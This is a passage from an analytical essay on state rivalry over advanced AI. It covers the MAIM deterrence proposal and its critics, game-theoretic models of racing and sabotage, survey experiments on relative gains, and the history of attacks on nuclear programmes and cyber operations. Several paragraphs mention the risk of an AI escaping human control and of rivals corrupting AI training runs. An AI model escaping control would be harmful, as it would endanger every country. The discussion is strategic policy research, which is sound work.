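A delay can still change who leads. Suppose B is six months ahead of A, and an attack delays B by nine months. A is then three months ahead, and if A continues its own programme, B has the same reason to attack that A had. If AI time horizons double every seven months, they more than double in nine, so even a short delay would be a serious setback. But the attacker would have to repeat the attack, probably against a better-protected target each time.

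Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can replace it with a system of verification, so they do not need sabotage to work forever. This weakens the objection about rebuilding, provided that states use the time to negotiate. If they use it to disperse and protect their data centres instead, the next crisis will be harder to contain.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

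Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question the fourth premise in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they argue that stopping its own AI development would leave a state about as badly off as suffering an attack, since it loses its programme either way. The state might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to B, trying to build it takes resources worth 20, and A's sabotage has a 70% chance of stopping the attempt. The attempt's expected value to B is 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. B goes ahead if it would otherwise have nothing, but it does better to stop short of superintelligence if it can then keep ordinary AI worth 30. Deterrence therefore works better when A objects to one dangerous activity, such as a recursion, than when it objects to advanced AI in general. Hendrycks and Khoja propose roughly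 this.

They add that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. That is true, but the protection might be worth the money. If B spends another 15 to reduce A's chance of success from 70 to 45 per cent, B's attempt is worth 0.55 × 100 − 35 = 20, twice as much as before. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat such hardening as a sign of hostile intent and a reason for stronger measures, so B might also provoke a more serious attack.

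Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear line, certainty about who attacked, and a retaliatory force that survives, and conclude that MAIM meets none of them securely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these conditions concern retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. A saboteur can set back a project without being identified. This answers the objection about attribution, and the difficulty of identifying attackers even makes sabotage less risky for them. But an attack that the target mistakes for an accident gives it no warning, so the attack may delay the project without deterring the next one.

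Escalation is a more serious problem. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think China might therefore prefer risking American dominance to attacking American AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat as evidence for their side, since no rival has tested it even though nobody knows exactly how damaging an attack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. Their example shows that a vague threat can deter, but it seems to have deterred destructive cyberattacks on American infrastructure, which are close to what MAIM requires a rival to be willing to carry out.

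Law and custom on such attacks are also unsettled. Rehman and colleagues call a threat to sabotage another state's AI "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence against a bid for total power. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that most people saw training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it did so in an existing conflict with the United States, not to stop a training run.

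### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked when AGI might lead a state to start a war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from a revised version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that the state expects
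- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable the state thinks conflict with its rival is

Burdette and Demelash think the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state that already has AGI and wants to remain the only one is more likely to launch a preventive attack than a state trying to stop a rival from getting AGI first. MAIM mostly concerns the second kind of attack.

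Their ranking fits the commitment problem, in which a state that would probably lose a war today gains little by starting one. A state with AGI may also expect its new defences to limit the damage from retaliation. But a weaker state can covertly sabotage a data centre without being able to win a war, so the ranking is a better guide to open attacks than to secret ones.

Patell and Guest note that experts differ dramatically on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the top of the range and Burdette and Demelash near the bottom. They may disagree partly about what leaders will believe. According to the revised study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets AGI first.

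Suppose A's leaders regard domination by B as half as bad as nuclear war, and think an attack on B's project has a 60 per cent chance of preventing domination. If they see a 5 per cent chance that the project would lead to domination, they should attack only if the added risk of nuclear war is below 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.5 per cent. If they see an 80 per cent chance, they should accept a risk of up to 24 per cent, even though the technology is the same.

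American participants in a series of RAND exercises reacted much like this. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly suggests that countries' beliefs about AI's progress may lead them to take greater risks with it in their nuclear forces.

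Clark thinks this leaves AI policy specialists with a dilemma. If they convince leaders that AGI will transform the world, they may make war more likely, but if they keep quiet, leaders will be unprepared. Keeping quiet seems unlikely to work anyway, because Amodei has already said publicly that a temporary lead could become a durable one. Specialists could do more good by telling leaders how uncertain such claims are, particularly the claim that nuclear retaliation would no longer matter.

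### Fear of success and fear of failure

A state may want to stop a rival's AI project because it expects the project to succeed, or because it expects the rival to lose control of what it builds. Only the first reason is about relative position, since an AI that escaped human control could harm every country, including the one that built it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the risk of losing control would give even a state's allies reason to be alarmed by a recursion.

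Both fears make sabotage more attractive, but they affect the comparison with progress differently. In the condition for sabotage, harm from a rival's accidents belongs in the spillover, s, as a negative amount. A's own programme carries the same danger, which makes building less worthwhile. Suppose each unit of capability, whoever builds it, brings A an expected loss of h. A unit of its own is then worth 1 − h to A, and removing a unit from B is worth ψ + h. Leaving out retaliation and other spillovers, sabotage pays more than progress when

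b/a > (1 − h)/(ψ + h).

| Expected harm per unit (h) | Required b/a if ψ = 0 | Required b/a if ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.14 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

When ψ is 0.5, even a fairly small fear of disaster (h = 0.2) lowers the required ratio from 2 to 1.14. A state that does not care about the gap will also sabotage its rival if it is worried enough about accidents and can attack effectively.

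However, the two fears call for different agreements. A state that fears only a loss of control should be glad to stop its own programme if its rival stops too, and should worry about an ally's reckless project as much as an enemy's. A state that fears only defeat may refuse an equal halt if it expects to win the race. Governments may well talk about safety when they mainly fear defeat, and offering them a mutual halt would be one way to find out.

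The choice of method also depends on the motive. The comment defending MAIM suggests that stealing a rival's model could count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. This makes some sense if A fears B's success, but theft is a poor choice if A fears a loss of control, because it leaves two copies of a dangerous model instead of one.

### The "suicide region"

We might expect a shared danger to slow both states down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. In his model, two states can each deploy AGI or wait, and the first to deploy is the leader. AGI is worth V, and deployment costs the leader I. It is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it isn't safe, both states lose D. If it is, the follower gets a share S of its value. The payoffs are

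Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. A state prefers to lead whenever V is above

I/[(1 − 2S)π].

But leading has a positive value only when V is above

[I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". There, each state would rather deploy first than second, even though it expects a net loss from deploying. Suppose the follower gets nothing, AGI is safe with probability 0.8, and deployment costs 10.

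| | D = 1,000 | D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of AGI above which leading beats following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Value of AGI above which leading is worth more than zero | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Doubling the cost of catastrophe leaves the first threshold where it was and makes the suicide region about twice as wide.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. Waiting therefore has a payoff of roughly zero, and the harm from a failed first strike counts fully against striking. With the same numbers, where π is now the chance that a first strike succeeds, the threshold for striking is 262.5 if D is 1,000 and 512.5 if D is 2,000. More destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive, but the prospect of a more destructive AI accident doesn't discourage early deployment.

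This depends on each state expecting the other to deploy. If V is 100 and D is 1,000, the leader gets −130, the follower gets −200, and both get zero if neither deploys. A state that trusts its rival to wait should therefore wait too. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate, so he reaches a gloomier conclusion than Abraham and colleagues, in whose model a large enough risk can lead both countries to hold back. His result shows that fear of catastrophe cannot restrain two states that don't trust each other to wait, but it doesn't show that this distrust is inevitable.

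A state that thinks itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If A puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.8 and B's at 0.7, and D is 1,000, A sees an extra benefit of 100 in deploying first. It would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, to keep B from doing so. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If both states think this way, the one more afraid of an unsafe deployment may move faster.

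The states in Tan's model cannot sabotage each other, but the model is easy to extend. Suppose A expects B to deploy and could permanently stop B without deploying anything itself. With V at 100 and D at 1,000, sabotage is better for A than deploying first as long as A loses less than 130 from it, including any losses from retaliation. If D is 2,000, A should accept a loss of up to 330. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the choice between deploying and sabotage, although it cancels out of the choice between leading and following.

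Tan prefers to change the payoffs. One proposal is to make a state or company post a deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys an AGI without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to raise the deployment threshold to the level that is best for both states together, which he admits is impossible for a global disaster. Another proposal is to share the prize, and the follower would have to get about 49 per cent of it in the example with D at 1,000. Inspections would calm the race while both states were far from AGI, but could set off a final sprint once they revealed that one state was close.

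### Making it safer to fall behind

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the United States should prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whoever gets there first. Their strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down. They took inspiration from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

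Such preparations would make a rival's lead less frightening. In the earlier example, leaders who saw an 80 per cent chance of domination, and thought it half as bad as nuclear war, would accept up to a 24 per cent risk of nuclear war to stop B's project. If better defences made B's lead only a tenth as bad as nuclear war, they should accept no more than 4.8 per cent. Their forecast of B's progress is the same, but an error in it would now do less harm. In the terms used for sabotage, resilience lowers ψ by reducing the harm that each unit of B's capability can do.

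The approach conflicts with MAIM over whether states should protect their data centres. MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to be harder to disrupt. If both countries followed their advice, sabotage would achieve less, so neither would have much reason to try it. If only the leader did, the laggard might attack before the protections were in place. Protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems first would be less provocative than protecting the laboratories.

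Resilience could also work alongside promises of restraint. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends both, along with mutual assurance, instead of threats of preventive attack. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They concede that this would be difficult if everyone knew the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. Adversaries who believe a promise today may stop believing it once the state that made it has far more power, and a later government may have different aims.

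But rivals are unlikely to be so certain. Suppose China's leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it to destroy their government. The overall risk to their government is 10 per cent. If an American promise of restraint reduced the last figure to 20 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 5 per cent, which might be too low to justify a war. The promise would not have to be fully convincing, and it might need to last only until China caught up.

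Resilience and restraint offer little protection against a rival losing control of its AI. Better defences could limit the damage from smaller accidents, which is part of Jackson's case for resilience, but they might fail against a system more capable than the people defending against it. A state that feared this would still want to stop a reckless project abroad, even if it completely trusted the government behind it.

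## What publics and governments have done about relative gains

We cannot directly observe how much a government minds falling behind a rival. But researchers have asked citizens how they feel about unequal gains, and have studied what governments did when a rival was catching up in industry or trying to build nuclear weapons. This evidence bears on k, Grieco's measure of how much a state minds a gap. It also bears on whether a state that minds a gap will do damage to close it, which k does not measure.

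### Disliking a gap without wanting to do harm

Eddy Yeung and Kai Quek separated these two attitudes in a survey experiment with 1,733 Americans in August 2018, early in the trade war with China. Some participants read about a plan to remove limits on imports, which would benefit both Americans and the other country's citizens. Others read about a plan to impose limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the other country's citizens. A random subset of each group also learned that the foreigners would gain significantly more than Americans under the first plan, or lose significantly more than Americans would gain under the second. The table shows how this information changed support for each plan on a seven-point scale.

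| Plan | Extra information | Change if the other country was China | Change if it was unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove import limits | Foreigners gain more than Americans do | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| Impose import limits | Foreigners lose more than Americans gain | −0.57 | −0.80 |

The first row is what Grieco would expect, although the −0.29 could be due to chance. The second row contradicts his formula. Suppose Americans gain 10 units from a plan and ψ, the rivalry weight, is 0.5. If the Chinese gain rises from 10 to 20, the plan's value to Americans falls from 5 to 0, so support should fall. If the Chinese loss rises from 10 to 20, the plan's value rises from 15 to 20, so support should rise. Support fell instead, even when China was the country that lost.

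The participants' explanations suggest why support dropped. When they learned that Chinese losses would be larger, the share who gave a reason based on concern for others rose by 16 percentage points, and the share who gave a selfish reason fell by as much. Most of those who expressed concern said they did not want foreigners to suffer. Fear of Chinese retaliation could also explain the drop, but participants did not mention it more often when the losses were larger.

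So a public can resent a rival's larger gain and still object to hurting the rival. We can add this objection to the condition for sabotage by counting each unit of damage to B as a loss of m to A's public. If we leave out spillovers and retaliation, sabotage benefits A more than progress when b(ψ − m) > a, where a unit of effort would either take b from B or add a to A. When ψ is 0.5, increasing m from 0 to 0.2 raises the required ratio of b to a from 2 to about 3.3. If m is larger than ψ, as the second row suggests it was for these participants on average, sabotage is worse for A than progress at any ratio.

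This is evidence against inferring that people who refuse a deal would also favour sabotage, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Yeung and Quek recruited people through an online marketplace for small tasks and described losses to ordinary citizens. Voters might feel less sympathy for the owners of a military data centre. A government can also keep sabotage secret, so public distaste probably restrains sabotage less than it would restrain an open tariff.

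### Which people mind gaps, and with which countries

Other experiments suggest that people differ widely in how they feel about a rival's gains. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim surveyed a representative sample of 2,350 Americans in December 2013. Some read about a trade policy that would create jobs in both countries, and others about one that would create just as many American jobs but cost the other country jobs. Average support on a four-point scale was almost the same, at 2.78 for one policy and 2.74 for the other.

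People reacted in opposite ways, which the average hid. Those who scored low on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone favours hierarchy between groups, preferred the policy that helped both countries, while those who scored high preferred the one that hurt the other country. So did the half of the sample who had said in an earlier survey that trade helps one country's jobs and hurts the other's. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of the policy that hurt the other country, and less supportive of the one that helped both. If half a country has a ψ of 0.3 and the other half has a ψ of −0.3, the average is zero, but government policy may depend on which half is in power.

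Some of this apparent rivalry may have come from a mistake. Mutz and Kim found that participants thought the United States gained more when the other country lost jobs, although the stated American gain was the same. A person who believes this would prefer the harmful policy even with a ψ of zero. Yeung and Quek point out that a policy that eliminates foreign jobs widens the gap but also harms people, so aversion to harm may have cancelled out some people's desire to get ahead.

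People's reactions also depend on the other country. Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro tested twelve trade scenarios that varied who gained more, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Americans most favoured restrictions when the United States lost ground to a rich enemy. This fits Grieco's list of what raises k, since an adversary's wealth can pay for weapons.

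David Rousseau's experiment fits the list less well. He asked Americans about a trade deal that would bring the United States small gains and its partner large ones. They were more willing to accept it with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Japan was an American ally, so they were probably thinking about economic competition as well as military danger. A model that derives ψ only from the threat of force would leave out the economic concern.

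Grieco also expected k to rise when a state's relative power is falling. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger tested a version of this in *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (2022), using parallel surveys of 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese in the winter of 2020–21. Participants considered a trade agreement after seeing a forecast that their country's economy would pull ahead of the partner's or fall behind it. A control group saw no forecast. The table gives average support on a scale from −2 to 2.

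| Forecast | American support | Chinese support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Own country falls behind an unnamed partner | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| United States falls behind China | 0.1 | Not tested |

The researchers describe the American drop from 0.7 to 0.1 as 86 per cent, which makes it sound larger than it was because the zero on their scale is arbitrary. If they had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, support would have fallen from 3.7 to 3.1, or 16 per cent. The fall is still substantial, but part of it may reflect dislike of China rather than fear of decline, because every American group that considered an agreement with China also saw the forecast of decline. Chinese participants who read that their country would overtake the United States also became less willing to trade with it, which rivalry over growth alone would not explain.

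Forecasts that a partner would rise reduced support for trade even when they didn't mention war or weapons. Forecasts of their own country's rise had little effect on either public's support for trade with an unnamed partner. If people react to AI in the same way, news that a rival is catching up could turn the leading country's public against an agreement just as the two governments have more reason to make one.

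### How the United States treated Japanese industry

A government may not act on its public's feelings, so we also need to look at policy. In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), Michael Mastanduno studied American policy towards Japan in the late 1980s, when Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in several industries. In each of his three cases (a fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television), some officials argued that the United States should stop Japan from gaining on it, but they did not always win.

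In June 1988 the United States and Japan agreed to develop a fighter together, the FSX, based on the American F-16. Critics feared that Japan would use what it learned to build airliners and compete with Boeing. *A Cautious Green Light for the U.S.-Japan Fighter Deal* (Brooks and Dunn, 1989) describes how last-minute opposition forced the new Bush administration to put off its decision until March 1989, which threatened the agreement. Concern about relative gains did not stop the deal, but it changed the terms. The administration went ahead only after it had secured a guarantee of about 40 per cent of the production work for American companies and restricted Japanese access to some of the aircraft's software.

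The United States acted on this concern more successfully with satellites. Japan was buying satellites from its own manufacturers to help them catch up with American firms. The United States threatened trade sanctions, and in 1990 Japan agreed to open its government purchases of non-research satellites to foreign bidders. Japanese manufacturers were not yet internationally competitive, so they lost much of the protected market in which they had hoped to improve.

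Concern about relative gains did not prevail in the American debate over high-definition television. American electronics companies asked for more than a billion dollars in government support and warned that a Japanese lead in television would become a lead in computer chips. The Bush administration refused, largely because its economic advisers objected to the government choosing which industries to support. Japan did not gain the dominance the companies had feared. American engineers soon developed a digital system that made Japan's analogue one obsolete.

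The cases show that k can be above zero between allies, as Grieco insisted, but they don't show that it was large. A government that ignored the gap might also have pressed Japan to buy American satellites, because American companies would have benefited from the sales. The limits on the fighter's software are better evidence of concern about the gap, because withholding the software brought the United States little income.

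The American government was also readier to restrain Japan than to pay for progress at home. Restraining Japan required negotiators and threats, while the television programme would have required a large subsidy that the government's own officials opposed. In the terms used for sabotage, a state may prefer restraint even when b is modest if political opposition to spending on progress makes a small, because money it does not spend adds nothing to its capability. This is less likely with AI, because private companies pay for most of its development in the United States.

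None of the three cases involved sabotage. American officials bargained with Japan, withheld technology and threatened sanctions, but there is no sign that they considered damaging Japanese factories. American controls on AI chips are a stronger policy of the same kind. They are evidence that the American government minds China's gains, but not that it would attack Chinese laboratories.

### Trade with friends and with possible enemies

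Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield (1993) looked for a similar pattern in 80 years of trade, starting in 1905. A country can use its gains from trade to buy more arms. Gowa and Mansfield called these extra arms a security externality, because the companies that trade do not take them into account. A possible enemy's extra arms are a threat, but an ally's may help protect both countries.

Researchers found that countries traded more within alliances than across them. The effect was stronger when two great powers dominated the world, as in the Cold War, than when there were several. An ally has fewer other partners to turn to when there are only two great powers, so it is less likely to become an enemy after growing rich.

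By this reasoning, ψ could be negative between close allies in military matters, since each would benefit from the other's strength even if it gained nothing else. If this held for AI, the United States might gain security from a better British model but lose security from an identical Chinese one. Grieco's formula rules out a negative ψ by keeping k above zero.

Later research makes the finding less certain. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, noted that studies of alliances and trade had produced inconsistent results. Allies also tend to have similar laws and governments, which makes trade easier whether or not they worry about arms. And a lack of trade with an enemy is poor evidence of a willingness to attack it, since most pairs of hostile countries trade little but don't attack each other's factories.

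### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes are probably the closest historical parallel to a dangerous AI project, because a rival can try to stop one before it succeeds. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons, or seriously considered doing so. They then tested statistically what made this more likely. They found three main predictors:

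- The two states had fought each other before.
- The state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.
- The two states had very different foreign policy interests.

All three suggest that states act when they feel threatened by a particular country, rather than whenever another country gains. The United States, for example, did not attack Britain's nuclear programme in the early 1950s. In Grieco's terms, k seems to vary greatly from one relationship to another, and to be high enough to lead to violence in very few of them.

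Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the risk of international condemnation seemed to deter states. This is surprising, and the individual cases give a different impression. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes several in which one or the other mattered:

| State that considered attacking | Target | Why it held back |
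|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1960s | China | Partly the expected military cost |
| India, 1980s | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | Partly fear of international condemnation |
| United States, 1994 | North Korea | Partly the expected military cost, and then a diplomatic agreement |
| United States, 2007 | A Syrian reactor | President Bush expected "severe blowback" |

The two findings may be compatible, because a state that plans an attack and is deterred at the last minute still counts as having seriously considered one. The threat of retaliation could therefore greatly reduce how often states attack without much changing how often they consider it. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Kahuta that her government then called off. If the same holds for AI, many governments might plan to sabotage a rival, but few would carry out their plans.

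The attacks that Fuhrmann describes against states without nuclear weapons hit only the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Most took place during wars, when the target was already doing all the harm it could and an attack risked little further retaliation. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime attacks since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007.

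That count covers only military strikes, so it leaves out covert sabotage such as the Stuxnet worm, which had wrecked Iranian centrifuges by 2012. An analyst who looked only at bombing would wrongly conclude that no one had interfered with Iran's programme in peacetime.

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The bombing went against the 2012 forecast, but it fits their view that past direct conflict makes such attacks more likely, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct attacks in 2024. It also suggests that relations between two states can become dangerous quickly.

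### Problems with the nuclear record

We know about these cases because somebody discovered a programme or published a plan, which can distort the pattern. Suppose democracies and autocracies are equally likely to plan attacks, but historians find out about 90 per cent of the democracies' plans and only half of the autocracies'. Democracies would look almost twice as likely to consider attacking. The record also leaves out programmes that states never started because they feared an attack, and programmes that stayed hidden could not become targets.

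Selection also affects estimates of how well attacks work. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks did less, because bombs often missed or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. Israel presumably attacked Iraq and Syria in part because each relied on a single important site, so a state that attacked a more dispersed programme should expect less delay.

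An attack can also change what the target and its suppliers do afterwards. After the 1981 raid, France, which had supplied Iraq's reactor, refused to help with Iraq's nuclear programme. But Iraq pursued nuclear weapons with more determination, and was close to getting them when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work. A value of b based only on the damage to the reactor would therefore be too high if Iraq's extra effort mattered more than the loss of French help, and too low if it mattered less.

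Kreps and Fuhrmann found that successful attacks on nuclear facilities came long before the target could have built a bomb, when they were hardest to justify in law. The same problem would arise with AI. A state that attacked early could disrupt a rival's project before the rival dispersed it, but would have little proof that the project was dangerous. If it waited for proof, the work might already be spread over many data centres.

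The most important difference between the nuclear cases and AI is how much the attacker gives up. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons well before 1981, and building more would have done little to protect it from an Iraqi bomb. Its *a* was close to zero, so even a modest *b* made attacking better than building. A government that diverts engineers from AI to sabotage gives up medical, commercial and military benefits, so its *a* is much larger. The nuclear record therefore probably overstates how readily states would choose sabotage over progress in AI.

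Attackers have also mostly chosen weaker targets. The American decision about China in the early 1960s is closer to today's rivalry. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his officials discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy China's nuclear plants. The United States did not go ahead, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### How often states spy, disrupt and degrade

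Cyber operations are cheaper and easier to hide than air raids, so they may be better evidence of what states do when open attack is too risky. Ryan Maness and colleagues maintain a dataset of publicly known operations between rival states, with 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. The approximate numbers in the table are calculated from the percentages.

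| Type of operation | Share of incidents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 61% | 264 |
| Disruption, such as forcing a website offline | 28% | 121 |
| Degradation, which does more serious damage | 10.7% | 46 |

States spied almost six times as often as they did serious damage. On a ten-point severity scale, where ten means mass deaths, few incidents reached five or six and none went higher.

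This pattern fits the idea that states usually prefer progress to sabotage, since stolen technology can improve the thief's own programme. But we can't estimate k from it. A state with a high k might still spy more than it sabotages, because spying is less likely to provoke retaliation and a successful spy can steal again. Many of the incidents also had nothing to do with technological rivalry.

Rivals made concessions in only 2.8 per cent of the incidents. This counts against proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, because they depend on the target giving something up. It matters less to a saboteur who only wants to delay a rival's programme, which does not require the rival's agreement.

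The counts depend on definitions as well. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) restricts sabotage to the "intentional, irreparable destruction of information, networks, or devices". Under this definition, corrupting an AI model in training would not count as sabotage if the developer could restore the model from a backup, even if the attack delayed the developer by two months.

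Covert sabotage is also under-recorded, as is espionage. The dataset compiled by Maness and colleagues relies on public attribution, so it omits operations that nobody noticed, that the victim took for an accident, or that the victim kept quiet about. The true share of damaging operations could be higher or lower than 10.7 per cent, depending on whether sabotage or espionage stays hidden more often. The table assumes that all disruption becomes public.

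| Share of espionage that becomes public | Share of degradation that becomes public | True share of degradation |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | One in four | 22% |
| One in five | One in two | 6% |

Both assumptions in the table are invented, but neither is absurd. AI sabotage could be especially hard to count because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons.

An operation can also change from espionage to sabotage. In February 2024, American agencies reported that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had gained access to the networks of American infrastructure operators, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Until such access is used to cause damage, it can look much like espionage. An intruder who copies an AI developer's model this year might be able to corrupt its training data the next, so the low number of damaging attacks in the past should not much reassure a developer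 that has just found an intruder in its network.
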